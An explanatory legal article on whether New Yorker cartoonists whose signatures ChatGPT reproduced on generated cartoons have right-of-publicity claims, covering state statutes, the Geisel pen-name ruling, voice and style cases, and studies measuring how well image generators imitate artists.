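# Right of publicity claims over AI imitations of living artists and cartoonists, and the commercial-use requirement

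## Forged cartoon signatures and the right of publicity

The right of publicity is a right under American state law to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity. It usually comes up in advertising, as when a company puts a singer's face on a poster without permission and the singer sues. AI image generators, which make pictures from written requests, can imitate a living artist's style and sometimes put the artist's name on the result, often outside advertising. Whether the artist then has a claim depends a good deal on what a state's law counts as commercial use.

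In August 2026 the country singer Dolly Parton and the British actor Tim Curry both died. A Parton fan asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon", and it produced a picture of the two arriving in heaven, Parton in a sequined dress and Curry in his costume from *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*. Parton remarks that she picked the right guest. The signature in the bottom corner is "BLOPER", the pen name of Brendan Loper, who draws for The New Yorker and had nothing to do with this cartoon.

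TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) reports that the fan posted the cartoon to Facebook and that it spread from there. One post on X collected 25,000 likes, according to the French news site Actu Alt Plus' *ChatGPT signe de faux dessins du New Yorker* (2026). Loper first heard of the cartoon from his twin brother. Strangers then wrote to ask whether he had drawn it, so at least some viewers thought the signature might be real. According to press reports, the fan's request named the magazine but no cartoonist. Loper's name therefore seems to have come from OpenAI's system and not from the fan, which will matter in deciding who "used" it.

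### What Nieman Lab found

The story became public on 5 October 2026, when Andrew Deck published *ChatGPT is adding real cartoonists' signatures to fake New Yorker cartoons* in Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. The Daily Cartoonist, a trade news site, reprinted a long passage from it in *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026). In online forums where people post ChatGPT's pictures, Deck found dozens signed with the names of New Yorker artists, including Pat Byrnes, Emily Flake, Jason Adam Katzenstein, Peter Vey, Harry Bliss and Joe Dator. In his own tests, ChatGPT produced cartoons with the signatures of George Booth, Liza Donnelly, Ellis Rosen and Saul Steinberg. In all, he found the signatures of more than 15 cartoonists.

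The forum pictures alone would be weak evidence, since a user could have asked for a particular signature, or pasted one in afterwards, without saying so. Deck's tests remove most of that doubt. But his total counts artists, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary request for a New Yorker-style cartoon produces one with a real person's name on it.

Among these artists, Steinberg died in 1999, Booth in 2022, and Vey more recently. Only some states let heirs enforce the right of publicity. California protects a person's identity for 70 years after death. New York does so for 40 years, but only for people who died after its law took effect in May 2021, which excludes Steinberg. Claims by living artists such as Loper, Flake and Byrnes are simpler.

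Byrnes's case is the clearest evidence that the system reproduces a particular artist's signature. Since his first drawing in the magazine in 1998, he has signed his work "P.Byrnes.", with a full stop at the end that hardly anyone else would think to add. Actu Alt Plus reports more than a dozen ChatGPT images with his name on them, and the signature ends with the full stop in every one.

OpenAI declined to explain how its models might have taken in the signatures. The New Yorker's parent company, Condé Nast, signed a multi-year licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024 whose terms are not public, but a spokesperson for the magazine told Deck that the company has never given any language model developer permission to train on its cartoons. The spokesperson also said that the company's standard freelance contracts do not allow it to license cartoons for that purpose. The artists keep ownership of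 their drawings, and the magazine gets to publish them first.

After Deck contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to show a warning when users asked for New Yorker-style cartoons, though accounts of this differ. The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* presents the warning's wording, "This prompt may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content", as OpenAI's reply to the reporter, and adds that the company has done nothing. TechSpot describes a notice that ChatGPT displays to users. TechSpot's version is more plausible, because the sentence reads like an automatic message to someone who has just typed a request. Either way, ChatGPT was still signing some generic cartoons with the names of real New Yorker artists when Deck's report came out.

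The warning concerns resemblance to other people's content, which is roughly a copyright worry. A drawing in no particular artist's style but signed with Emily Flake's name doesn't resemble anyone else's content in that sense, yet Flake might object to the use of her name. A filter that blocks requests mentioning The New Yorker will also miss a user who asks only for a cartoon about a dog in a bar. Once Deck contacted OpenAI, the company could no longer claim to be unaware of the signatures, which has some legal weight because one of the statutes below requires a knowing use.

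### How a signature gets into a generated picture

Developers train image generators on many pictures, most of them paired with text such as a caption or nearby words on a web page. In one common design, software adds noise to a picture, the model tries to recover the original using the text as a guide, and the software adjusts the model to reduce the error. Repeating this process across the whole collection links words to visual patterns in the model. If enough captions pair "New Yorker cartoon" or "Brendan Loper" with a certain kind of ink drawing, using those words in a prompt leads the model to produce drawings of that kind.

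Besides captions, a model learns from the pictures themselves, which include signatures. Nearly every New Yorker cartoon has one near its lower edge, so a model that has learned to produce convincing New Yorker cartoons has also learned to put handwriting there. The training procedure doesn't distinguish that handwriting from a lampshade or a necktie. A signature that recurs in the same form across hundreds of drawings tends to come out legibly, while a rare one is more likely to come out as a scribble. Similarly, Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, put versions of the photo agency Getty Images' watermark on some of its pictures. Frank Landymore mentions Getty's lawsuit as a precedent in his Futurism article on the cartoons, *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (2026).

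A cartoonist's name could also be added before the image generator starts work. In at least some versions of ChatGPT, a language model first expands the user's short request into a longer description, and that model, which can name many cartoonists, could include one. The full stop after Byrnes's name counts against this as the whole explanation, since a model writing a name from general knowledge would more likely produce "Pat Byrnes".

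This is how such systems work in general, but OpenAI has not explained this case. TechSpot calls the explanation obvious, and it is probably right that the training data included signed cartoons. Where those cartoons came from is less clear. Deck points out that people regularly share cartoons on blogs and social media without a licence or the original context, so a model could have learned Loper's signature from copies that neither he nor the magazine supplied. Whether that copying was lawful is a copyright question, separate from whether OpenAI may put Loper's name on a new picture.

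### Where the right of publicity came from

Loper had known for some time that AI companies were harvesting his drawings, but the use of his name crossed a line for him. He told Deck that his signature is a certificate of authenticity, and that "It really is a brand." He also said, in a remark that Landymore repeats, that the forgery felt like "a violation of my personhood." The first remark concerns the commercial value of his name, and the second his dignity. American courts took up complaints about dignity first, and the right of publicity grew out of them.

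The right of publicity in New York began with a lawsuit that failed. Around 1900, the Franklin Mills Company advertised its flour with about 25,000 prints bearing the portrait of Abigail Roberson, a young woman from New York State who had never agreed to it. The prints hung in shops and saloons, where people who knew Roberson recognised her, and she alleged that the shock had put her to bed. She sued the mill and the company that had printed the posters. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three. Chief Judge Alton Parker found no right of privacy in existing law, feared a flood of lawsuits with no clear boundary, and left the matter to the legislature. In dissent, Judge John Clinton Gray argued that Roberson had as much of a property right in the commercial use of her face as an author has in a piece of writing.

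The decision was unpopular, and the legislature acted within a year. New York's 1903 statute made it a crime to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue. Its successors, sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, are still in force. In New York at least, the commercial-use requirement that troubles the cartoonists today comes from this statute, which legislators wrote to address the kind of advertising in the flour poster case.

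In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), Georgia's Supreme Court allowed a claim for invasion of privacy without a statute. The insurer had run a newspaper advertisement that paired a photograph of the artist Paolo Pavesich with a testimonial he had never given about the benefits of its policies. Like Katzenstein and Loper, Pavesich complained that someone had publicly linked him to something he had not endorsed.

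Privacy law was a poor fit for people who made a living from being known. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), Haelan had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to put their photographs on cards sold with its gum, and its rival Topps obtained pictures of some of the same players for its own cards. Topps argued that the 1903 statute protected only the players' feelings, so a player could promise not to sue Haelan but had no right to sell it, which left Haelan with nothing to enforce against anyone else. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that, apart from any right of privacy, a person has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, including the power to grant someone the exclusive privilege of publishing it. He suggested calling this a "right of publicity". He observed that famous people do not usually suffer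 bruised feelings when their faces appear in advertisements, but feel cheated when nobody pays them.

Other courts adopted the idea slowly and unevenly. New York's highest court later held that the state had no judge-made right of publicity, only the statute, so the state where Frank coined the phrase does not recognise the right in the form he gave it. In 1960 the torts scholar William Prosser sorted the privacy cases into four kinds, one of which was the appropriation, for the defendant's advantage, of the plaintiff's name or likeness. Many states based their law on that formula, which does not mention advertising.

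The right of publicity varies by state. It rests on statute alone in New York, on judge-made law alone in New Jersey, and on both in California. Most other states recognise the right in some form, but they differ on which marks of identity count (Indiana's statute extends to gestures and mannerisms), whether the right survives death, and how closely the use must be tied to commerce. A forged signature may therefore give a cartoonist in one state a claim that a cartoonist in another state lacks.

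### What a plaintiff has to prove

California is the most useful place to see the elements laid out. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and California's courts have a long line of cases, many of them brought by Hollywood actors. Under the state's common law, meaning the part that judges have developed, a plaintiff must show four things. Courts often take the list from *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), Clint Eastwood's suit against the *National Enquirer*:

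1. The defendant used the plaintiff's identity.
2. The defendant appropriated the plaintiff's name or likeness to the defendant's own advantage, "commercially or otherwise".
3. The plaintiff did not consent.
4. Injury resulted.

California's statute, Civil Code section 3344, dates from 1971 and covers the use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or for advertising or selling them. A plaintiff who relies on it has to prove the common-law elements and two more:

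5. The defendant used the identity knowingly.
6. There was a direct connection between the use and the defendant's commercial purpose.

The word "knowingly" is in the statute's opening sentence. The direct connection comes from a later passage about commercially sponsored media, under which a person's appearance in a sponsored broadcast, for example, does not need consent merely because the broadcast carries paid advertising. Courts have made direct connection a general requirement. Plaintiffs usually bring the common-law and statutory claims together, because the common-law claim can survive even if the statutory claim fails for lack of knowledge or direct connection.

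Some of this is easy to match to the BLOPER cartoon, which bears Loper's pen name without his consent. Even if the magazine's contracts had allowed training, they would not help OpenAI on consent, because permission to learn from a drawing is not permission to sign the artist's name to another one. Injury is arguable. Loper can point to distress and to a signature that is now weaker evidence of his authorship, though he may find it hard to identify a lost sale or commission.

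The difficulties concern advantage, knowledge and direct connection, and they differ for each possible defendant. The fan used the picture as a tribute to a dead singer and gained only attention from it. OpenAI runs a business and charges many of its users, but it did not choose Loper's name for this picture in the way that Franklin Mills chose Roberson's portrait, and it did not present the name to customers as a reason to buy.

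James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who works on the internet and intellectual property, nonetheless suggested the right of publicity as a possible claim for the cartoonists when Deck interviewed him. Actu Alt Plus reports that, under his suggestion, a cartoonist would have to prove that the images serve a commercial purpose. The same article contrasts this with French law, which protects an author's name for life with no such condition.

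In New York the condition holds in full, because the statute covers only advertising and trade. California's common law is looser on paper, because its test includes the words "commercially or otherwise". Grimmelmann's condition also leaves open whose purpose counts. A court could look at the single picture, which is a fan's noncommercial joke about two dead stars, or at the service that made it, whose owner sells access to a tool that produces New Yorker-style cartoons, some with a New Yorker cartoonist's signature on them.

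## An artist's name, pen name and signature as legal identity

A court must find that the picture used the artist's identity before it considers commercial purpose. Apart from its style, which courts treat separately, the only thing in the Parton cartoon that points to Loper is six letters in a corner. A court would ask whether state law covers that kind of mark and whether people who see it think of him.

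### Which marks the statutes list

State statutes list the marks of identity they protect, and the lists differ.

| Statute | Marks of identity | Signature listed? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Civil Rights Law § 51 (living people) | name, portrait, picture, likeness, voice | No |
| New York, Civil Rights Law § 50-f (dead people) | name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness | Yes |
| California, Civil Code § 3344 | name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness | Yes |
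| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | any identifying attribute, including name, signature, photograph, image, likeness, voice | Yes |
| Indiana, right of publicity statute | name, voice, signature, photograph, image, likeness, distinctive appearance, gestures, mannerisms | Yes |

Indiana's statute has the longest list of protected aspects of identity, but it protects only people whose identity has commercial value. An established New Yorker cartoonist could probably show that, while someone who has sold two drawings to a local paper might not.

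The New York legislature added voice to the civil provision of the state's 1903 law in 1995, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. The current text, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Action for injunction and for damages* (2024), also includes likeness but not signature. The state's newer law for dead people does include signature, according to the text on Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*. If George Booth was living in New York when he died in 2022, and his signature had commercial value, his heirs can rely on the word "signature" in the newer law, while a living New York cartoonist can't.

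A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that New York doesn't protect a living person's signature, because the legislature included "signature" in one section, left it out of another, and left it out again when it added likeness.

A readable signature is best understood as a name written by hand. Judge Learned Hand treated it that way in *Neyland v. Home Pattern Co.* (1933), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Hand wrote that Harry Neyland, a painter of ships, had used his name in connection with a painting, "for he signed it." If an artist uses his name by signing a picture, a company that puts the same signature on another picture seems to be using it too. The omission of signatures from New York's list therefore matters mainly for signatures that nobody can read as a name.

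California's section 3344 lists signatures, but a defendant could argue that the handwriting on the Parton cartoon is the image generator's and not Loper's. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the section did not cover an imitation of Bette Midler by a singer whom an advertising agency had hired, because the voice in the commercial was the imitator's own. (Midler still had a claim under the common law.) The argument probably fails for a forged signature, which contains the artist's name, while an imitated voice doesn't contain the singer's. Still, it gives a plaintiff a reason to plead "name" as well as "signature".

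### Whether people recognise the person

A listed attribute counts only if it identifies the plaintiff. Under the Illinois statute, the attribute must identify the person to an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener. California's statute has a similar rule for photographs. Someone looking with the naked eye must reasonably be able to tell that the person in the picture is the plaintiff.

Courts have not required much to show that an image identifies someone. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), a company advertised a cellulite treatment with a photograph of a woman and her small daughter bathing, taken from behind with neither face visible. The woman's husband recognised them in a magazine, and New York's highest court said a jury should decide whether the picture identified them. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), a television commercial for cigarettes showed the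 racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher's car. Viewers could not make out his face, and the commercial's makers had changed the car's number, but the federal appeals court in California held that the car's unusual markings could still identify him.

Loper has good evidence that people identify him by his pen name. TechSpot reports that in May a stranger contacted him on Instagram to warn him that the name was on a ChatGPT image. In August, strangers wrote to ask whether he had drawn the Parton picture. These messages are stronger evidence than his twin brother's, which a defendant could dismiss as family knowledge. The test has never required that everyone recognise the plaintiff, and few Americans in 1902 could have identified Abigail Roberson. Loper can therefore meet the test even though people who had never heard of him would have seen only an odd word that looks like a misspelling of "blooper".

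A name can also match the plaintiff's without referring to the plaintiff. When a woodcarver named T.J. Hooker sued over the television police series *T.J. Hooker*, a federal court in Illinois dismissed his publicity claim in 1982, because nothing suggested that the producers had meant him or traded on his reputation. Prosser had already argued in 1960 that the law protects a name as a symbol of someone's identity and gives no one exclusive rights to the name itself.

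### Pen names and the Dr. Seuss dolls

That principle ought to favour pen names, which often identify an artist better than a birth name. The law in several states supports this view. The Illinois statute defines a name to include any other name by which a person is known, and Washington's includes assumed names and nicknames. In *Hirsch v. S.C. Johnson & Son* (1979), Wisconsin's highest court allowed the football player Elroy Hirsch to sue over a shaving gel called Crazylegs, his nickname as a player.

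New York took the opposite approach. Its main ruling on an artist's pen name is *Geisel v. Poynter Products, Inc.* (1968), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The defendants in that case had far better excuses than OpenAI has.

Theodor Seuss Geisel, who wrote and drew as Dr. Seuss, sold 23 pages of cartoons to Liberty Magazine in 1932 at $300 a page. They were full of invented animals with names such as the Put-Your-Nose-Here Terrier, according to an earlier ruling in *Geisel v. Poynter Products Inc* (1968). The magazine's owners wound it down in 1950 and sold the rights to about 17,000 items from its back issues. In the 1960s Liberty Library Corporation, which had ended up with those rights, looked for ways to make money from them. It offered to let Geisel join in or buy his cartoons back, and he refused. In 1967 it licensed Donald Poynter, a toy maker in Cincinnati,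 to turn the animals into dolls.

A lawyer told Poynter not to look at any other Dr. Seuss book or television programme while he worked, and the judge found that he had used only the Liberty drawings. He made six small two-colour vinyl figures, each with a round tag around its neck. One side of the tag read "From the Wonderful World of Dr. Seuss", and the other had a blank where the child could write the creature's name, followed by "from Dr. Seuss' Merry Menagerie". The closest thing in the case to a forged signature was the tag's copy of the distinctive lettering in which Geisel's pen name appeared on all his books.

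Geisel sued in March 1968 and asked the court to stop the defendants from using "Dr. Seuss" in any manner without his consent. For four weeks a temporary order barred them from using the name with any toy or other product. On 9 April Judge William Herlands replaced it with a narrower order, which prohibited the defendants from representing that Geisel had created, designed, produced, approved or authorised the dolls. The dolls went back on sale with a new tag that credited them "Exclusively" to Don Poynter and added, "Based on Liberty Magazine Illustrations by Dr. Seuss". The imitation lettering was gone, and the two men's names appeared in type of the same size on the display box.

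After a trial, Herlands held that the old tag violated the federal law against false designations of origin, because it falsely implied that Geisel had designed or authorised the dolls. He made the April order permanent but approved the new tag as accurate. Geisel argued that "based on" implies the artist's approval, but Herlands disagreed and compared the dolls to a musical comedy based on a book. Geisel received no damages, because he had not shown that the tags injured him or deceived any buyer. The publisher Bennett Cerf had testified for him that magazines in 1932 bought only the right to print a drawing once. Herlands didn't believe this, and held that Liberty had acquired every right in the cartoons, including the right to make them into dolls.

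Geisel also sued under section 51 and lost that claim outright, although he had never consented and Herlands had no doubt that the defendants had used "Dr. Seuss" for advertising or trade. One reason was that "Dr. Seuss" did not count as a "name" under the statute. Herlands relied on *Jaggard v. R. H. Macy & Co.* (1941), a case about a dress designer, Ginette Jaggard, who worked as "Ginette de Paris". A New York court held there that the statute does not protect a name that someone takes only for business. It made no difference that Seuss was Geisel's real middle name.

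The result is strange because the statute protected "Theodor Geisel" but not "Dr. Seuss", the name far more people would have recognised in 1968. *Geisel* does not bind New York's own courts, because it was decided by a federal trial judge applying state law. The judge, Herlands, cited no decision on pen names by the state's highest court, and in 1937 a federal appeals court had noted that New York's courts had yet to settle the question. A cartoonist suing in New York could reasonably ask a judge not to follow *Geisel*, but the judge might follow it anyway.

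### New York's exception for an artist's own works

In dismissing the claim, Herlands also relied on section 51, which since 1921 has let anyone use an artist's name in connection with works that the artist has "sold or disposed of" under that name. Without this rule, a gallery that bought a signed painting would need the painter's written consent to advertise it under the painter's name. In *Shaw v. Time-Life Records*, a suit by the bandleader Artie Shaw, a New York court called the rule a "limited exception".

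*Neyland* shows how limited the exception is. Neyland had let an art magazine photograph his painting of a whaling ship for an article about him. The *Ladies' Home Journal* then printed a crude version of the ship as an embroidery design for a pillow, with a note that it "comes straight from the painting by Harry Neyland", and readers could buy the pattern for 25 cents. The defendants relied on the exception, but Hand rejected the defence because Neyland had never sold the painting. He read the exception as an implied licence that passes to whoever acquires the work itself, and then to later owners, but not to someone who merely copies it, even with permission.

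Neyland won his appeal and a new trial even though the note in the *Journal* was true, so a claim under section 51 does not require deception. An accurate label such as "in the manner of Brendan Loper" could violate the statute if a company used it in trade without his written consent.

The exception did apply in *Geisel*. Geisel had sold the cartoons, and his pen name was on every page. He objected that he had sold drawings, not dolls, but Judge Herlands found the dolls substantially related to the drawings and thought that was enough.

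OpenAI might try to build on this, but its argument would be weak. Loper sold signed cartoons to The New Yorker, and ChatGPT's picture is arguably related to them if it draws on what a model learned from them. But Poynter worked from particular drawings, and his licensor owned every right in them. OpenAI bought no cartoon from Loper, and under Hand's reading even a licence to copy the cartoons would not have carried a right to trade on his name. Nor is the Parton picture a version of any cartoon that Loper is known to have drawn. The exception exists so that people can name the author of a work truthfully, and here the wrong author is named. Herlands wrote, when discussing unfair competition, that one cannot attribute to an artist a work he did not create.

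It would be harder to decide whether the exception applies if ChatGPT reproduced a real Loper cartoon, signature included. His name would then be on his own work, although OpenAI would still be only a copier in Hand's sense. Loper would have a weaker complaint about the use of his name but a much stronger copyright claim.

### Harder signatures

In California, BLOPER is probably both Loper's name and his signature, and the messages from strangers show that it identifies him. In New York, much depends on how a judge classifies it. Press reports call it a pen name, and a court that agreed could reject the claim as Geisel's was. Calling it a signature wouldn't help, because signatures aren't on New York's list of what it protects for living people. Loper's best argument is that BLOPER is his name, shortened. Herlands described "Dr. Seuss" as a pseudonym "rather than a surname", and BLOPER contains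 Loper's whole surname after his first initial. OpenAI could reply that "Dr. Seuss" also contained a real name. But Geisel had added a title and dropped his surname, while Loper left out only a space and most of "Brendan". BLOPER therefore looks more like an abbreviation than an alias, and a court that wanted to distinguish *Geisel* could do so fairly easily.

Pat Byrnes's signature, "P.Byrnes.", is an ordinary initial and surname, so the pen-name rule shouldn't be a problem for him anywhere. There may be other people called P. Byrnes, but the full stop at the end makes it much harder to argue that the signature refers to one of them. The Daily Cartoonist printed the AI version above the real one, and a jury could make the same comparison. If ChatGPT had instead written "P.Byrmes." with the same spacing and full stop, it would not have used his exact name, but readers of the magazine might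 well have recognised the signature, much as viewers could recognise Motschenbacher's car with the wrong number on it. In that case, California's list would serve him better than New York's.

A close-up of the Parton cartoon in May (2026), *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, shows the signature at the bottom right. An illegible scribble in the same place suggests that somebody signed the picture, but not who. If the scribble blends several artists' handwriting, none of them has a claim. But some signatures are recognizable by their shape, even to people who can't make out the letters. An artist with a signature like that could sue over a good imitation in California, Illinois or Indiana. In New York the artist would have to persuade a court that an unreadable mark is a "name", or perhaps a "likeness", and neither argument looks promising. Mark Mayerson,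 commenting on The Daily Cartoonist's article, suggested that cartoonists register their signatures as trademarks, which is a separate protection with its own requirements.

**Shared names.** Nobody can claim every use of "J. Smith". If two cartoonists sign that way, a court would look at the rest of the picture and how it reached the public to decide which one the name refers to. A request for a New Yorker-style cartoon points to the J. Smith who draws for The New Yorker, and so does a drawing in her style. Style therefore helps to show whom a name refers to, even if the law gives her no right in the style itself. The other J. Smith would be in the woodcarver's position, unless his own readers also thought the picture was his.

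The Parton fan's prompt named no cartoonist, but the signature on the picture is still Loper's name. In *Cohen* the court asked whether people could identify the plaintiffs from the advertisement itself, and people scrolling past the Parton cartoon see the signature but not the prompt. It is worse for the artist if a user asks for a Brendan Loper cartoon and ChatGPT returns an unsigned one, because viewers would have only the drawing to identify him by.

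## Artistic style and why courts separate it from identity

Copyright is little help to an artist whom only the manner of an unsigned picture identifies, because it doesn't protect a style as such. Some writers have therefore turned to the right of publicity instead. Their argument runs like this:

1. The public can recognise some artists by their manner alone.
2. The right of publicity protects whatever identifies a person.
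3. The right should therefore protect the manner of those artists.

In *When Style Becomes Substance*, published on the website of a Northwestern University law journal, Yi (2026) argues that once a model can connect an artist's name with a way of drawing and produce new pictures to match, the style has become a stand-in for the artist. Yi adds that buyers may choose the imitation over an original, and that people may associate artists with subjects they would never have chosen. Several artists who sued the maker of Stable Diffusion tried a similar theory about their "artistic identities" but later withdrew it.

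### Whether the law protects whatever identifies a person

In California this claim has a good deal of support, mostly from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. The first case was *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1974), which a racing driver brought over a cigarette commercial. Since 1966 Lothar Motschenbacher had painted all his cars solid red, with a narrow white pinstripe that no other driver used and a white oval behind the number 11 where other cars had a circle. The commercial used a stock photograph that happened to show him driving. Its makers added a spoiler with the word "Winston" on it and a speech balloon that made the driver seem to praise the cigarettes, but they left the paintwork alone. Several viewers recognised the car and assumed that Winston was sponsoring it. The appeals court considered that enough to overturn the trial judge's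 ruling that the driver was anonymous.

Like an artist's style, Motschenbacher's pinstripe was something he chose and anyone could have copied. But the photograph actually showed him, and viewers could tell from the markings that he was the driver.

The Ninth Circuit's *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) arose from nineteen Ford advertisements set to songs of the 1970s. Ford's agency, Young & Rubicam, tried to hire the original singers. Bette Midler's manager refused when he learned that the job was a commercial, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Some people who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing. The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture.

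Judge John Noonan asked why the agency had gone to this trouble if Midler's voice had no value to it. He wrote that a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face, and called what Midler wanted to protect "more personal than any work of authorship". He limited the ruling to cases where an advertiser deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He wrote that Midler would have lost if she had claimed rights in the song itself, as Nancy Sinatra had in 1970 when she sued over a Goodyear commercial that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'".

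Noonan's reasoning is hard to apply to painters and cartoonists. A singer has her voice even if she never makes a record, but a drawing style exists only in drawings, which are works of authorship and therefore fall under copyright law.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), the parties disputed the line between voice and style. The advertising agency Tracy-Locke had modelled a Doritos radio commercial on "Step Right Up", a 1976 song by Tom Waits, who was well known for refusing to do commercials. The agency turned down a respected singer with a deep, bluesy voice and hired Stephen Carter, a musician who had worked on his imitation of Waits's gravelly singing for more than ten years. On the day of release, an executive at the agency asked its lawyer about the risk. The lawyer warned that Waits might sue but thought the suit would fail because the law does not protect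 a singer's style. The executive had told him only that the commercial had the same feeling as Waits's music, not how much the singer sounded like Waits. A jury awarded Waits more than $2 million.

The defendants said they had deliberately copied Waits's style but not his voice. They asked the judge to tell the jury that style includes mood, phrasing and timing, that no singer can own a style, and that copying one could not make them liable. The judge declined, and the defendants argued on appeal that the jury might have held them liable for copying style. The appeals court disagreed because the judge's instructions on this claim concerned only voice, and Waits's own lawyer had agreed in front of the jury that the law did not protect style. The judge had also told the jury that it could find the defendants liable only if people familiar with Waits's voice believed he was singing, and that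 it was "not enough that they were reminded of plaintiff".

That last instruction could help a style claimant because it depends on what listeners believed. Loper could argue that he was in Waits's position if an unsigned cartoon in an advertisement made regular readers of The New Yorker believe he had drawn it, but not if it merely reminded them of him. However, the appeals court pointed out that the instruction in effect added a requirement of actual confusion to the test in *Midler*, and it gave no opinion on whether that was correct. On Waits's separate federal claim for false endorsement, the judge did let the jury consider his style as evidence that listeners would think he had endorsed the chips.

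The best authority for protecting style came from the same court in the same summer. In *White v. Samsung Electronics* (1992), an advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the television game show where Vanna White turned the letters. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." The court held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the California statute, but it let her common-law claim go to trial. Yi quotes the court's explanation that the common-law right is more than "a laundry list of specific means of appropriating identity". Each detail of the advertisement meant little alone, but together they left little doubt who the advertiser had in mind. In 1994 a jury awarded White $403,000, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*, a page of course notes.

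Yi relies on *White* because a style also combines features that mean little one at a time. If a gown, a wig and a job can together make up White's identity, an artist's recurring choices might make up the artist's. But the robot identified White by standing in her place. The Parton cartoon depicts Dolly Parton and Tim Curry, and its style could show, at most, who drew them. A cartoon of Loper at his drawing board would be closer to White's robot.

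When the full court refused to rehear *White* in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, objecting that advertisers would now break the law merely by bringing a celebrity to mind. White would have lost under the instruction that the Waits jury heard, because the robot could only remind people of her.

A federal trial court in Michigan was less generous in *Romantics v. Activision Publishing, Inc* (2008). An edition of the video game *Guitar Hero* included thirty songs from the 1980s, among them a new recording of The Romantics' hit "What I Like About You". The game's publisher had licensed the song, but the band complained that the new version imitated its distinctive sound. Judge Nancy Edmunds found that Michigan had never recognised a publicity right in a voice, let alone in the combined sound of several. She added that the band would lose even under the California cases, because it had no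 evidence that anyone could identify its sound apart from that one song. The lead singer on the original recording had left the band and was not suing. The band's musicologist had compared the two recordings but had not analysed the band's sound separately from the song.

That reasoning would also be a problem for cartoonists. Loper would have to show that readers recognize his style in drawings with new subjects and new jokes, not only in drawings close to cartoons of his they have already seen.

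Edmunds also thought the game had not exploited the band commercially. None of its advertising mentioned The Romantics, and a caption told players that the song was "as made famous by" them. In *All the things the Romantics don't wanna hear*, law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2008) doubted that the caption should have mattered, noting that a publicity claim doesn't usually depend on whether anyone was confused. She suggested that the real reason was the band's absence from the advertising. Michigan does not confine identity to names and faces. In 1983 a federal appeals court applying Michigan law sided with the television host Johnny Carson against a company that sold portable toilets under his catchphrase, "Here's Johnny". Partly because of that case, Right of Publicity Roadmap rates it as likely that the state protects a celebrity's persona.

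These rulings support a weaker claim than the one Yi needs. Some courts, especially in California, protect features outside the usual list when they identify a particular person. But none of these plaintiffs won on style alone, and Waits, who had the best chance to argue that style alone is protected, conceded that it is not.

### Whether people recognise artists by manner alone

Many readers of The New Yorker could recognize an unsigned drawing by Saul Steinberg or George Booth. It is less clear how many working artists have a style that people recognize, or whether people would still recognize it in an AI imitation. Computer scientists have tried to measure something close to this.

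Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, tested Stable Diffusion on 70 living artists who published or sold their work and had more than 100 images each in the model's training dataset. They prompted it for "Artwork from" each artist, then had CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, choose among 73 labels for each image (the 70 artists and three general ones such as "Digital Artwork"). Over ten rounds, CLIP picked the artist named in the prompt 81.0% of the time, and the result was almost the same with a set of 250 artists. With 70 randomly generated names in place of the artists' names, CLIP got six right, or 8.6%, compared with 1.4% for blind guessing.

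Casper and colleagues also compared the imitations with one real picture by each artist, taken from a Google image search. They measured whether the picture was closer to the 10 imitations of that artist than to the 690 imitations of the others. It was closer for 63 of the 70 artists, by a statistically significant margin. But when they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, 16 of the 70 still passed, so some of the closeness must come from things that many artists share, such as a common subject or medium.

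In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested a tool called ArtSavant. They collected about 91,000 pictures by 372 artists from WikiArt and used 80% of them to train software to identify a picture's artist. On pictures held back from training, it named the right artist 72.8% of the time. When it took a majority vote across each artist's pictures, it identified 89.3% of the artists.

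The researchers then gave three image generators prompts that combined the title of a real work with its artist's name, such as "the starry night by Vincent Van Gogh". By the same majority vote, the classifier identified the right artist for an average of only 20.2% of the 372. It recognised fewer than one in five generated pictures for about half of the artists, and at least 75% for sixteen. Those sixteen included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, as well as Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka, who were both alive at the time.

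The gap between 81% and 20% probably comes more from differences between the tests than between the artists. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, including artists' names, and Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP model to read its prompts, so the generator and the model judging its output linked names to pictures in similar ways. ArtSavant's classifier was trained on the artists' actual work, which makes it the better guide to whether an imitation resembles the real thing. Its rule was strict, though, because a match required at least half of the pictures. Both studies used image generators from 2022, which were far worse than today's. Moayeri and colleagues expected that copying of styles might become more common as models improved.

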